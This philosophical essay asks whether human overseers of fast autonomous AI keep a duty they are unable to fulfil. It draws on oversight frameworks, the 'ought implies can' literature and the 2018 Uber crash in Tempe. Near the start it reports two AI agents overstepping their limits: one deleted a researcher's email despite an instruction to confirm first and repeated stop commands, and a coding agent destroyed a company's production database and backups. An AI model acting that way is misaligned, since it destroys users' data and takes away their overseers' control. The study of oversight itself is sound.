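# Ought implies can and the duty to oversee autonomous AI

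## Duties, abilities and people who supervise machines

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an automated system and intervene when it goes wrong. Companies rely on it to manage risk, and some laws require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer's main duty is to stop the system before it does harm. But according to the principle that "ought implies can", which not all moral philosophers accept, a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. If the principle is true, an overseer's duties depend partly on whether the system is slow and transparent enough for them to oversee.

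In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, gave her email access to OpenClaw, an AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks by itself. Yue had told it to confirm before acting. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it began deleting her messages at speed, and that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) adds that repeated commands to stop had failed. Yue said the instruction to seek approval was lost during "context compaction", when an agent condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Accounts differ on how much was deleted, as the database entry describes an attempt, while the researcher Kate Crawford, whom Ahmed quotes, spoke of the entire inbox.

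Yue had time to run, but a supervisor may have only seconds. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the whole production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with the backups. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent did this in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Suppose PocketOS had assigned an employee to watch the agent's log and stop the agent before it destroyed any data. The employee would have had to spot the command in a log that may scroll faster than anyone can read, work out that it would reach the live database, and get to a stop button before the call took effect.

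Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call this a speed mismatch: the time to harm is shorter than the time a person needs to understand and react. Counting from the first visible sign of trouble, the overseer can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm.

Better displays can shorten the time an overseer needs to respond, and a system that works in stages can lengthen the time available. Telling the overseer to try harder has little effect on either.

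### Duties before the harm and blame after it

The employee's instruction creates a prospective duty, a duty to ensure that something happens or that someone prevents it. Blame concerns what has already happened, but in everyday speech people use "responsibility" for both. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, distinguishes them with the example of a scientist who handles a glass tube of deadly toxin. If a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles and breaks the tube, she is causally responsible for the deaths that follow. If she drops it on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which means that she is a proper candidate for blame or punishment. Whether or not anything breaks, she has a role responsibility to check the tubes for cracks and make sure the room is sealed. An overseer's duty to watch and intervene is also a role responsibility.

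Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, likewise ground prospective duties in roles. A driver, for example, must guard against collisions because she is the driver. They also adopt the philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that responsibility after an event depends on responsibility before it, which also sets its scope. On that principle, nobody can decide whether to blame the PocketOS employee before establishing what the employee had a duty to do. Anyone who starts from the harm and looks for the nearest person risks making the overseer what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

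### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

What an overseer can do depends partly on where the job sits in the process. Engineers and lawyers speak loosely of people being in, on or out of "the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define two of these terms causally. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. A computer that waits for approval has a human gate, while one that allows a short time for a veto and then goes ahead has a human switch. A person out of the loop is neither a gate nor a switch. Manheim and Homewood include "none" among the types of direct human involvement, and mention a car's fuel injection,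 which runs too quickly for anyone to supervise in real time.

The same person can have different roles in different functions of one machine. In an example from Baum and Laux, an automated car needs the human to confirm each lane change, which puts the human in the loop. The car picks its own route unless the human overrides it, which puts the human on the loop. It also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct as it happens, so for braking the human is not on the loop in real time. If the human can set the braking sensitivity beforehand, Baum and Laux count that as another way of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory.

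Neither position guarantees the ability to oversee. Someone who clicks "approve" on every item without judging any of them is a gate in the causal sense but, as Baum and Laux point out, oversees nothing. A switch doesn't provide that ability either if nobody can reach it in time. The imagined employee at PocketOS is on the loop according to the job description but probably out of it for those nine seconds. The company could have moved the employee into the loop by requiring approval before every deletion. However, Baum and colleagues stress that reviewing each individual action takes away the autonomy for which people deploy agents.

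### The argument and the ways to respond to it

The difficulty takes the form of a short argument.

1. The overseer has a duty to prevent the harm.
2. A person has a duty to do something only if that person is able to do it.
3. The overseer is unable to prevent the harm.
4. Therefore the overseer has no duty to prevent the harm.

Steps 2 and 3 together imply step 4, which contradicts step 1. Anyone who wants to keep the duty as it stands must therefore reject step 2 or show that step 3 is false.

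Step 3 needs some care because what a person is able to do changes over time. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, but she could a little later at the Mac mini, so "Yue could not stop it" is true of only some minutes of that day. Earlier, she could also have kept the agent away from her full inbox. Her "rookie mistake," as she called it, was to try the agent on a small "toy" list of emails and then release it on an inbox too large for the safeguard she had used in the trial.

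Someone who accepts steps 2 and 3 can go on in several ways.

- Drop the duty. The overseer owes nothing with respect to this harm, and perhaps nobody does. The people whom the system may injure then have no one whose job it is to protect them.
- Weaken its content. The overseer must watch with care, attempt to intervene and report what happened, all of which is possible even if the harm occurs.
- Move it to an earlier time, when someone could still do something: test the stop command, cap the number of messages that the agent may delete, keep a backup out of its reach.
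- Give it to someone else, or to a group. The manufacturer, the employer or several parties together may be able to do what the overseer alone cannot.
- Forbid the deployment. Baum and colleagues take this line for systems that nobody can make genuinely overseeable; the obligation, they hold, is then to defer deployment.

Dropping the duty accepts the conclusion. Weakening, moving or reassigning it replaces the duty in step 1 with a different one, which must also satisfy step 2. Reassigning the duty from an employee to an employer, for example, doesn't help if the employer can't stop the system either. A ban prevents the situation from arising, but it also prevents whatever good the system would have done, and it too presupposes that someone is able to refrain. The responses can also be combined. An employee might keep a duty to watch and report while the employer acquires a duty to install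 a working stop button.

### What an overseer needs in order to be effective

To apply step 3 to a real overseer, we need an account of what the ability to oversee involves. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer one in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they count an overseer as effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

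Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this may require a stop button. For software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the fault. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option", and Yue's commands from her phone seem to be one too. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge can be far from complete.

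Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can the job itself, if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person cannot stay attentive. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees an admissions system and overwrites the results of highly ranked applicants of colour. Such a person may have all the power and knowledge the role requires.

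Time pressure can leave two of the conditions unmet at once. A few seconds' warning may be too little for the overseer to understand what is happening, and if the system accepts an override only for a split second, the overseer may be unable to press the button in time. But speed does not always rule out effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when an overseer hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would injure a worker. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting requires. That complicates step 3, because many overseers can catch some failures but not others.

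Of the four conditions, power, knowledge and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, according to Sterz and colleagues, while effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. Someone who lacks one of the first three can claim to have been unable to act, but someone who lacks only the intention could have acted and did not want to, which is a poor reason for cancelling a duty. People in the role seem to notice whether they have real options. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants with a meaningful choice. These perceptions do not prove what duties the participants had.

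Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, rework the conditions into questions that an organisation can check. Three concern monitoring: whether the relevant information is available in time, whether the overseer can detect it, and whether they interpret it correctly. Two concern intervention: whether the overseer is capable of acting, and whether a suitable action is feasible in the circumstances. They no longer list self-control separately, and now include lapses of attention among the things that impair detection.

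The finer division of knowledge is useful because it distinguishes a warning that never reached the screen from one that the overseer missed and one that the overseer saw and misread. These failures are perhaps not equally excusable. The treatment of intervention is less suited to the question of whether inability removes a duty. Gaube and colleagues count willingness as part of capability, alongside authority and skill, and economic cost as part of feasibility. That makes sense for anyone who wants oversight to work. But an overseer who dreads the cost of halting a production line can still halt it, and Sterz and colleagues insist that an unattractive option is a real one. Answering the question therefore requires an account of ability that excludes willingness.

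Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct or halt single outputs, systemic overseers such as developers look for patterns and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. When nobody in the real-time layer can stop a harm, a developer may still have been able to prevent it a month earlier. They leave open the question of what to do where meaningful oversight is not achievable.

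The later sections apply the four conditions, as Sterz and colleagues define them, to nine cases, and use the finer questions about monitoring where these help. In each case it matters what the overseer was asked to do, what the overseer could do, and when anyone could last have prevented the harm.

### Gaps in blame and gaps in control

Much of the philosophical literature on autonomous machines begins with the question of who is to blame for what they do. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that the manufacturer or operator of a learning machine can in principle no longer predict its behaviour, and so cannot fairly be held morally responsible or legally liable for it. He concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ways of ascribing responsibility cannot close. Others deny that there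 is such a gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that no one is to blame for some of the harms these machines cause, and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators and others involved with the machine.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a control gap as a discrepancy between the causal control that an agent exercises and the moral control that it should have. The imagined employee at PocketOS faces such a gap from the first shift, before any data are lost, and would face it even if the AI agent never made a mistake. A control gap can also exist when it is clear who is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk, drives anyway, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. On the chapter's account, the driver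 is still responsible despite having no control during the seizure, because the decision to drive was free and informed. Accepting that verdict would not have given anyone control of the car, and the driver's last chance to prevent the injury came before the seizure began.

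## Whether a duty requires the ability to fulfil it

Roman lawyers had a maxim that nobody can have an obligation to do the impossible, and most moral philosophers today accept some version of it. They usually trace it to Kant, but Gardner (2013) notes in *Reasons and Abilities* that Kant argued from duty to ability. He held that people must be able to obey the moral law because they ought to obey it. An overseer who pleads inability argues in the opposite direction, from "cannot" to "no duty". Whether the plea succeeds depends on what "ought" and "can" mean and when each applies.

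### Stating the principle

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a version with an explicit time index:

If at time t a person ought to do A, then at t the person has the ability and the opportunity to do A.

A person has a duty only while able to fulfil it, but the act itself may come later. A traveller can have a duty in the morning to keep an evening appointment, because it is still possible then to keep it. If the traveller misses the flight at noon and can no longer keep the appointment, the duty ends. On this principle, Summer Yue, while still holding her phone, could have had a duty to run to the Mac mini and stop the agent there, but not a duty to prevent the next deletion.

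Vranas uses "ability" to mean the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and "opportunity" to mean a situation in which the person can use that ability. Reluctance doesn't remove an ability, so someone who cannot bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet is still able to do so. Nobody has the opportunity to beat a chess player who refuses to play. Similarly, an overseer who knows how to stop a system but whose console has lost its connection has the ability but not the opportunity.

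Knowledge here includes knowing how. Vranas's later paper *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey* (2018) describes a person who has forgotten the combination of a safe. This person can dial any ten-digit sequence, including the right one, but is unable to open the safe without forcing it. But someone can be able to do something without being likely to succeed. For example, a chess player may be able to beat an opponent who usually wins.

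This duty is also "objective", meaning it depends on the facts and not on what the person has reason to believe. If the stop button doesn't work and the overseer cannot know this, the overseer has no objective duty to stop the system with it, but may well have a subjective duty to press it.

Other versions define ability differently. *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* cites one by the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, which adds that the person must be psychologically able to do the act and that doing it must not be strictly out of their control. The addition could matter for an overseer who still has the skill and knowledge, and has not decided to stop looking, but whose attention has failed after hours of watching nothing happen.

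### Arguments for the principle

Vranas derives the principle from three premises.

1. If a person has an obligation to do something, the person has a reason to do it.
2. If a person has a reason to do something, doing it is one of the person's potential actions.
3. If doing something is one of a person's potential actions, the person can do it.

The conclusion follows, so a critic has to reject a premise. The third is true by definition, since Vranas uses "potential action" to mean something a person can do, not just something we can conceive of the person doing. I can conceive of lifting a truck with my bare hands, but it is not a potential action of mine. The first premise only links obligations to reasons of the same kind, such as moral obligations to moral reasons. The argument depends mostly on the second. Vranas finds it almost tautological, because reasons for action must surely concern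 possible actions, just as reasons for belief concern possible beliefs. But he admits that it may be more controversial than the principle that ought implies can.

Gardner denies that having a reason to do something requires the ability to do it. He argues that people in wheelchairs who cannot board a bus because its doors are too narrow have a reason to lobby for wider doors, and that the simplest explanation is that they already have a reason to travel by bus. Vranas thinks this view leads to absurdity. If a person had a reason to do whatever would be good, a parent might have a reason to run faster than light to save a baby from a train. Gardner can avoid that example, because he recognises reasons only for what at least one conceivable human being could do. But it is not obvious why other people's abilities should determine what reasons a person has. Gardner also limits his argument to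 reasons and leaves duties for another occasion, so someone could agree with him about the bus and still deny that anyone has a duty to board a bus they cannot enter.

David Copp offers a different defence, which appeals to fairness and to the purpose of moral requirements. In one of his examples, a man is drowning, and sharks would attack Aurelia, a swimmer, before she could reach him. This seems enough to conclude that morality does not require her to rescue him. Demanding the rescue would be unfair to her, and it would be pointless because a requirement is supposed to guide what people do and this one could not guide her.

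The appeal to fairness is strongest as an argument against blaming Aurelia. It less clearly removes her duty, because she might have a duty and a perfect excuse for not fulfilling it. Gardner observes that anyone who offers inability as an excuse has already conceded that they ought to have acted. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a long-standing critic of the principle, accepts the charge of unfairness. He told the Duke Chronicle for *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016) that many people think it unfair that someone ought to do what they cannot, but "that's the way morality is".

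The appeal to guidance is harder to dismiss. R. M. Hare imagined a sailor whom a gale is driving onto the French coast. The sailor can wonder whether the boat will land in France but cannot decide whether to land there, and Hare thought this also rules out asking whether the sailor ought to. Gardner answers that a reason to do something is not always a reason to try. The wheelchair user has no reason to push at a door that is too narrow, but the reason to travel still guides the lobbying. This is a good answer where there is time to lobby. A duty to stop the deletion cannot guide an overseer who has nine seconds left, although the same duty might have led someone to install a better control months earlier.

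### People who lose the ability and seem to keep the duty

The philosopher Michael Stocker gave a well-known counterexample in 1971. A man knows that he ought to pick up broken glass from a path where children walk barefoot, but a few of the children tie him to a tree. He could naturally protest that they are keeping him from something he ought to do, which suggests that he still ought to do it.

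Defenders reply that people use "ought" for more than present duties. Vranas discusses a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at 9 am but boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. If he phones her at 8:57, she may well say that he ought to be there by 9. But she could say much the same at 9:01, when he clearly no longer has a duty to arrive by 9. Her words may therefore express blame, or a view of what would have been fitting. If he asks what he should do now, she will tell him to come back as soon as he can. Stocker's man may likewise mean that the children have taken away a duty he had, or that somebody should deal with the glass.

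The man on the plane caused his own inability, and cases like this are the most difficult for the principle. In Sinnott-Armstrong's version, Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a film, just because he wants to, in a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place. He can then no longer arrive by six, so if the principle is true, he seems to have got rid of his duty to meet Brown by going to the film.

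According to Vranas, Adams breached a duty by going to the cinema, because as long as he had a duty to meet Brown, he also had a duty not to make the meeting impossible. Once it was impossible, the duty to be there at six lapsed and others took its place, such as a duty to apologise. People can blame him for going to the film and for its bad consequences, including Brown's wasted evening. Kahn, in *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can*, goes further and argues that a debtor who squanders the money the day before a payment is due has, by doing so, already failed to fulfil the obligation to repay, so no obligation is left to escape.

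In response to the suspicion that defenders say this only to save the principle, Vranas points out that everyone must accept that the duty ends at some time, and that the dispute is only about when. Suppose you promised to return a friend's rare book by 9 am but left it in a distant country. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would suit your friend just as well. You clearly ought to buy it and hand it over by 9. You do not have a duty to deliver both copies, so the duty to return the original must have ended before the deadline. The example shows that a duty can end early when a substitute is available, but it helps less with Adams, who has no substitute for the meeting.

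In *Ought Implies Can or Could Have*, Bassford finds the lapse mysterious. A duty that binds a person all things considered does not normally vanish unless a more pressing duty overrides it or someone excuses the person from it, and Brown has not excused Adams. Bassford proposes that "ought" implies "can or could have", so it is enough that the act was possible when the person took on the duty. On this view, at half past five Adams still ought to meet Brown at six. The drawback is that Adams then has a duty he can do nothing to fulfil. The proposal also needs supplementing to cover people who were never able to comply, such as a customer who orders coffee after deliberately leaving her wallet at home. Bassford says that her duty to pay was never binding all things considered, which seems lenient.

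For many overseers, it makes no difference whether Bassford's or Vranas's principle is right. The imagined employee at PocketOS could not have stopped a nine-second deletion on any day of the job, and did nothing to cause that inability. Under either principle, the employee never had a binding duty to stop it. An overseer who mutes the alarms to get some sleep is more like Adams, and so is a company that buys a system too fast for its staff to stop. The Knight Capital case raises the further question of whether such a company must then build the missing controls.

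Peter Graham argues against the principle that ought implies can from cases in which a bystander may use force. Suppose a surgeon with an irresistible compulsion is about to kill one patient to save five others with the organs. It seems permissible to stop the surgeon by force, even though five people will die instead of one. A natural explanation is that the surgeon would be acting wrongly, and so has a duty to refrain despite being unable to. But the patient's right not to be killed may be enough to explain why force is permissible, since a bystander may also stop a runaway truck that threatens the patient, even though a truck has no duties.

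### The cost to the rest of moral theory

Even if each counterexample has an answer, the answers may add up to a complicated theory. In 1983 Julia Driver pointed out that three claims cannot all be true: whoever makes a promise has an obligation to keep it, obligations require ability, and people sometimes make promises they cannot keep. The simplest response would be to drop the claim that obligations require ability. Vranas would instead drop the claim that every promise creates an obligation. In one example, a very poor woman promises her son a château in France if she wins a thousand dollars in the lottery. On Vranas's view she has no obligation to keep this promise, because a thousand dollars would not be nearly enough to buy a château.

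Apologies raise a similar problem. A careful driver who skids in a storm and injures someone will want to apologise, but if the driver could not have avoided the accident, the principle implies that there is no breach of duty to apologise for. Vranas replies that "I am sorry you had to wait; I was unconscious in the hospital" expresses regret without admitting wrongdoing. A person can still have a duty to explain what happened, because that duty may arise when an obligation goes unfulfilled, even if the person did not violate it. For the same reason, overseers might have a duty to explain a harm they could not have prevented.

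Another objection, which seems to me the weakest, is that the principle demeans people with disabilities by denying them duties that others have. A person who cannot lift a heavy object has no duty to lift it but may have many other duties, and moral standing plausibly depends on being able to have duties at all.

### What people say when researchers ask them

If "ought" implied "can" by virtue of its meaning, competent speakers should refuse to say that someone ought to do what they know the person cannot do, just as they refuse to call a woman a bachelor. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments that tested this. In one, Walter has promised to fetch Brown from the airport, but a serious car accident leaves him physically unable to go. Participants chose among four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able"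 or "not able". Eighty per cent chose the statement that Walter was obligated but not able to go. When asked about blame instead, 97 per cent said that he was unable to go and not blameworthy.

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that participants were summarising the story, in which Walter first has an obligation and then loses the ability. They ran the airport case again with the original wording, and 88 per cent chose "obligated, but not able". Another group had four options: "obligated, even if not able", "not obligated, because not able", and two on which Walter was able. In this group, 88 per cent chose "not obligated, because not able" and 5 per cent chose "obligated, even if not able". In a follow-up with the original wording, Kurthy and colleagues asked 31 people who had answered "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that Walter was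 still obligated after he became unable, and 23 said no.

With a clearer question, 126 of 127 participants denied that Walter still had the obligation. The majorities were smaller where the stakes were higher or the person had a special role. In one case, a playground safety worker sees broken glass and is suddenly paralysed, and 86 per cent said that he had no obligation to remove it. In another, a lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, and 79 per cent said that she had no obligation to save both. Some who disagreed wrote that she should at least try, which is a different duty and one that she can fulfil. In a third, a paralysed bystander sees a girl drowning, and 73 per cent said that the bystander had no obligation to save her.

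Walter and the safety worker are blameless. *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016) compared blameless inability with inability that is the person's own fault. In the first experiment, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version he leaves on time but his car breaks down, and in the other he decides that he doesn't want lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated, from −50 to 50, their agreement that at 11:45 Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. When the car broke down, 68 per cent disagreed, but when Adams stayed at home on purpose, 60 per cent agreed. In a second experiment, "ought" ratings correlated with ratings of blame but not with ratings of ability.

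In *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (2016), Henne, Chituc and colleagues conclude that the principle is not true by virtue of the concepts "ought" and "can", and that this makes it hard to see why it would be true at all. They suggest that philosophers accept it because they confuse what people ought to do with what people are to blame for not doing.

The word "still" makes this result harder to explain away than the one about Walter. But Michael Hannon repeated the question for the case in which Adams stays at home, then asked participants what they had meant. Cohen reports in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* that 70 per cent agreed with the statement at first, and 58 per cent of those then said that Adams ought to have met Brown because he should have left earlier. So at most about three in ten of all participants thought he had a duty to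 do what was by then impossible. Cohen also doubts the correlation with blame, because the breakdown in the second experiment was again not Adams's fault, and anyone who blamed him for it may have misread the story.

A survey cannot decide whether the principle is true, and Vranas holds that a conceptual truth can be hard to see. When the question specifies the time, surveys consistently find that most people think someone who is blamelessly unable to fulfil a duty no longer has it. Results differ for people who made themselves unable to fulfil it. An overseer who never had a working stop button can therefore claim the support of common opinion with more confidence than one who muted the alarms.

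### An "ought" that guides and an "ought" that describes an ideal

Both sides may be right about different uses of "ought". Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, distinguishes between using "ought" to deliberate or give guidance, to express an ideal, and to assign praise or blame. When people deliberate, they consider only what the person can do, so "ought" implies "can". When they describe an ideal, they don't limit themselves to what the person can do. In one example, a woman on a beach, Aurelia, can truly say that she ought to save a man but cannot get past the sharks. When people assign blame, "ought" implies "can" unless the person is to blame for the inability.

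This easily explains most of the examples. A student who went to the cinema has no essay three minutes before the deadline. In the sense of "ought" that concerns blame, the student ought to hand one in, but repeating this doesn't help if the student sincerely asks what to do now. Turri (2017), in *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"*, makes a related proposal that "ought" claims have two functions, describing people's responsibilities and encouraging people to fulfil them.

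Bradley's distinction also affects the overseer's argument. A company may write that its overseers "must ensure that no harmful output reaches a customer". As an ideal, this may be true even of an overseer who cannot manage it, because it would be best if nothing harmful got through. But an ideal does not tell the overseer what to do at a given moment. If the company later disciplines the overseer for falling short, it is assigning blame, and an inability that is not the overseer's fault then becomes relevant. A duty that an employer assigns and expects someone to act on must be of the guiding kind, and Bradley, who rejects "ought implies can" in general, accepts it for duties of that kind.

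### One fault, five hundred faults and a duty to keep watching

"Can" may also refer to either a general or a specific ability. A good swimmer tied to a chair has the general ability to swim, but not the specific ability to swim there and then. Some interpreters of Kant, including Barbara Herman and Markus Kohl, think that duties require only the general ability. Kohl's example is Meg, who has healthy legs and runs to pull a child out of the road, but gets a cramp on the way. Her attempt was rational, so Kohl thinks that she must have had a duty to aim at the rescue. Kahn replies that a duty to attempt the rescue, which Meg can have without a duty to succeed, is enough to explain why her attempt was rational.

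The PocketOS employee has the general ability to read a log and press a button. On Herman's and Kohl's reading, that might be enough for the employee to still have a duty to stop the deletion. On Vranas's reading, the employee also needs the opportunity to stop it, which nine seconds may not provide. I think Vranas's reading is better for a duty to stop one particular harm, because it would be odd to tell someone to stop this deletion now on the ground that they can generally read a log and press a button.

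Long periods of oversight raise a further problem. Imagine an overseer who catches each fault in a system's output with probability 0.99. Over a year the system produces 500 faults, and whether the overseer catches one has no bearing on whether the overseer catches another. The chance of catching all of them is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.7 per cent. On average five faults get through. The chance of a perfect record drops below one half by the 69th fault. For an even chance of catching all 500, the overseer would have to miss only about one fault in 720.

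The principle may permit a duty to catch all 500 faults, because this overseer may have the ability to do so. The lifeguard in Kurthy and colleagues' story can save either swimmer but not both, because reaching one puts the other out of reach. Catching one fault, however, does not prevent the overseer from catching the next. Vranas's chess player also suggests that long odds alone do not remove an ability. The better objection to such a duty concerns fairness and guidance. An overseer who worked at this standard all year would breach the duty more than 99 times in 100, and could not learn from the breach what to do differently.

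The average also doesn't show which faults the overseer was able to catch. One overseer may have a 1 per cent chance of missing each of 500 faults, while another always catches 495 of them but misses five that never appear on the screen. Both have an average catch rate of 99 per cent, but only the first had the specific ability to catch the faults they missed. To say that an overseer ought to have caught a particular fault, we need to know whether it was visible for long enough to a person in that position.

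A standing duty to watch requires less ability than a duty to catch every fault. Bassford distinguishes duties with a deadline from repeat duties, such as a student's duty to attend class throughout a semester. The duty to stop a particular deletion has a deadline, and it presupposes the specific ability to stop that deletion in time. The duty to watch is a repeat duty, which presupposes the general ability to notice and respond to faults and a regular opportunity to use that ability. This requires a readable display, a working control and enough rest to stay attentive. The duty to watch remains even if nobody could have caught one particular fault. Kurthy and colleagues make a similar point about the paralysed safety worker, who keeps his role and its usual duties even if he has no duty to remove the glass at that moment.

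But if the opportunity never arises, the standing duty loses its basis too. An employee whose log always scrolls too fast to read can sit in front of it and report that it is unreadable, but cannot usefully watch it.

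## The Uber test driver in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Unlike the imagined employee at PocketOS, she had a working brake pedal and several seconds to use it, but investigators concluded that she was looking at her phone. Whether she could have prevented the death depends partly on whether she could have paid attention, and decades of research suggest that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails.

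### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor data and cameras. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber required operators to monitor the road and the software, keep their hands over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. The automation switched off immediately if the operator steered, braked or accelerated. Vasquez had been on public roads for about 39 minutes that night. The software had alerted her to take over once, briefly, and the car had then driven itself for 19 minutes.

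| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a bend, about 243 feet from the crash site | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and suppresses braking | Still looking down |
| 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
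| 0.2 | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The radar detected Herzberg early enough. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each change discarded the record of where she had been. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

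By then only hard braking could have helped, and the design left that to the operator. When avoiding a collision required braking above a set limit, the software delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator when the delay began, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If braking within the limit still could not prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Vasquez's only warning came 0.2 seconds before the collision, far less time than a person realistically needs to resume control.

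An operator watching the road would not have needed the warning. Drivers in a bend rarely look beyond their own lane, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive operator might not have noticed Herzberg until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. Stopping from 44 mph takes about 2.1 seconds of full braking, so that operator would still have had nearly two seconds to notice her and start braking, or 3.5 seconds counting from the radar's first detection.

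This calculation understates the time the operator had to react, because a braking car covers less ground than one at a steady speed. A car that slows evenly from 44 mph to a stop in 2.1 seconds travels about 70 feet. At full speed it would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds. An operator who saw Herzberg at the end of the bend could therefore have taken about 2.7 seconds to react and still have stopped in time.

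Herzberg's visibility is less certain. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but that officer knew what to look for. In the car's video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night judged that a person would have seen considerably more than the camera recorded. They concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and they were right to qualify that conclusion.

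### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber's engineers set both to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally. With no reaction from the driver, the standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and was running both systems together.

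Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, who did the recording on a tablet. The company told the NTSB that the tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change let it put more cars on the road. But the sole operator had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice a lapse in attention.

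A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber had reason to check, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that on March 13, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put a second operator back in every car.

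### Two findings about one operator

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. In apparent tension with this, it also found that Vasquez's prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". Automation complacency is inadequate monitoring of an automated system, usually because the system seldom fails.

The finding about reaction time concerns her opportunity to act. She also had the skill. Uber had trained her for three weeks, partly on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience, fatigue and ignorance of the system as factors. She had causal power, one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Another is epistemic access, and she had the kind that mattered most, a clear line of sight to Herzberg, although the software did not alert her that it was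 failing to classify Herzberg correctly.

The finding about complacency concerns whether Vasquez could control her attention. If monotony had made her unable to pay attention, what she could have done while attentive would matter little, just as it does not help a swimmer tied to a chair that she could swim if untied. But "typical" behavior is not necessarily unavoidable. For example, drivers typically exceed the speed limit on an empty road, although most of them could slow down.

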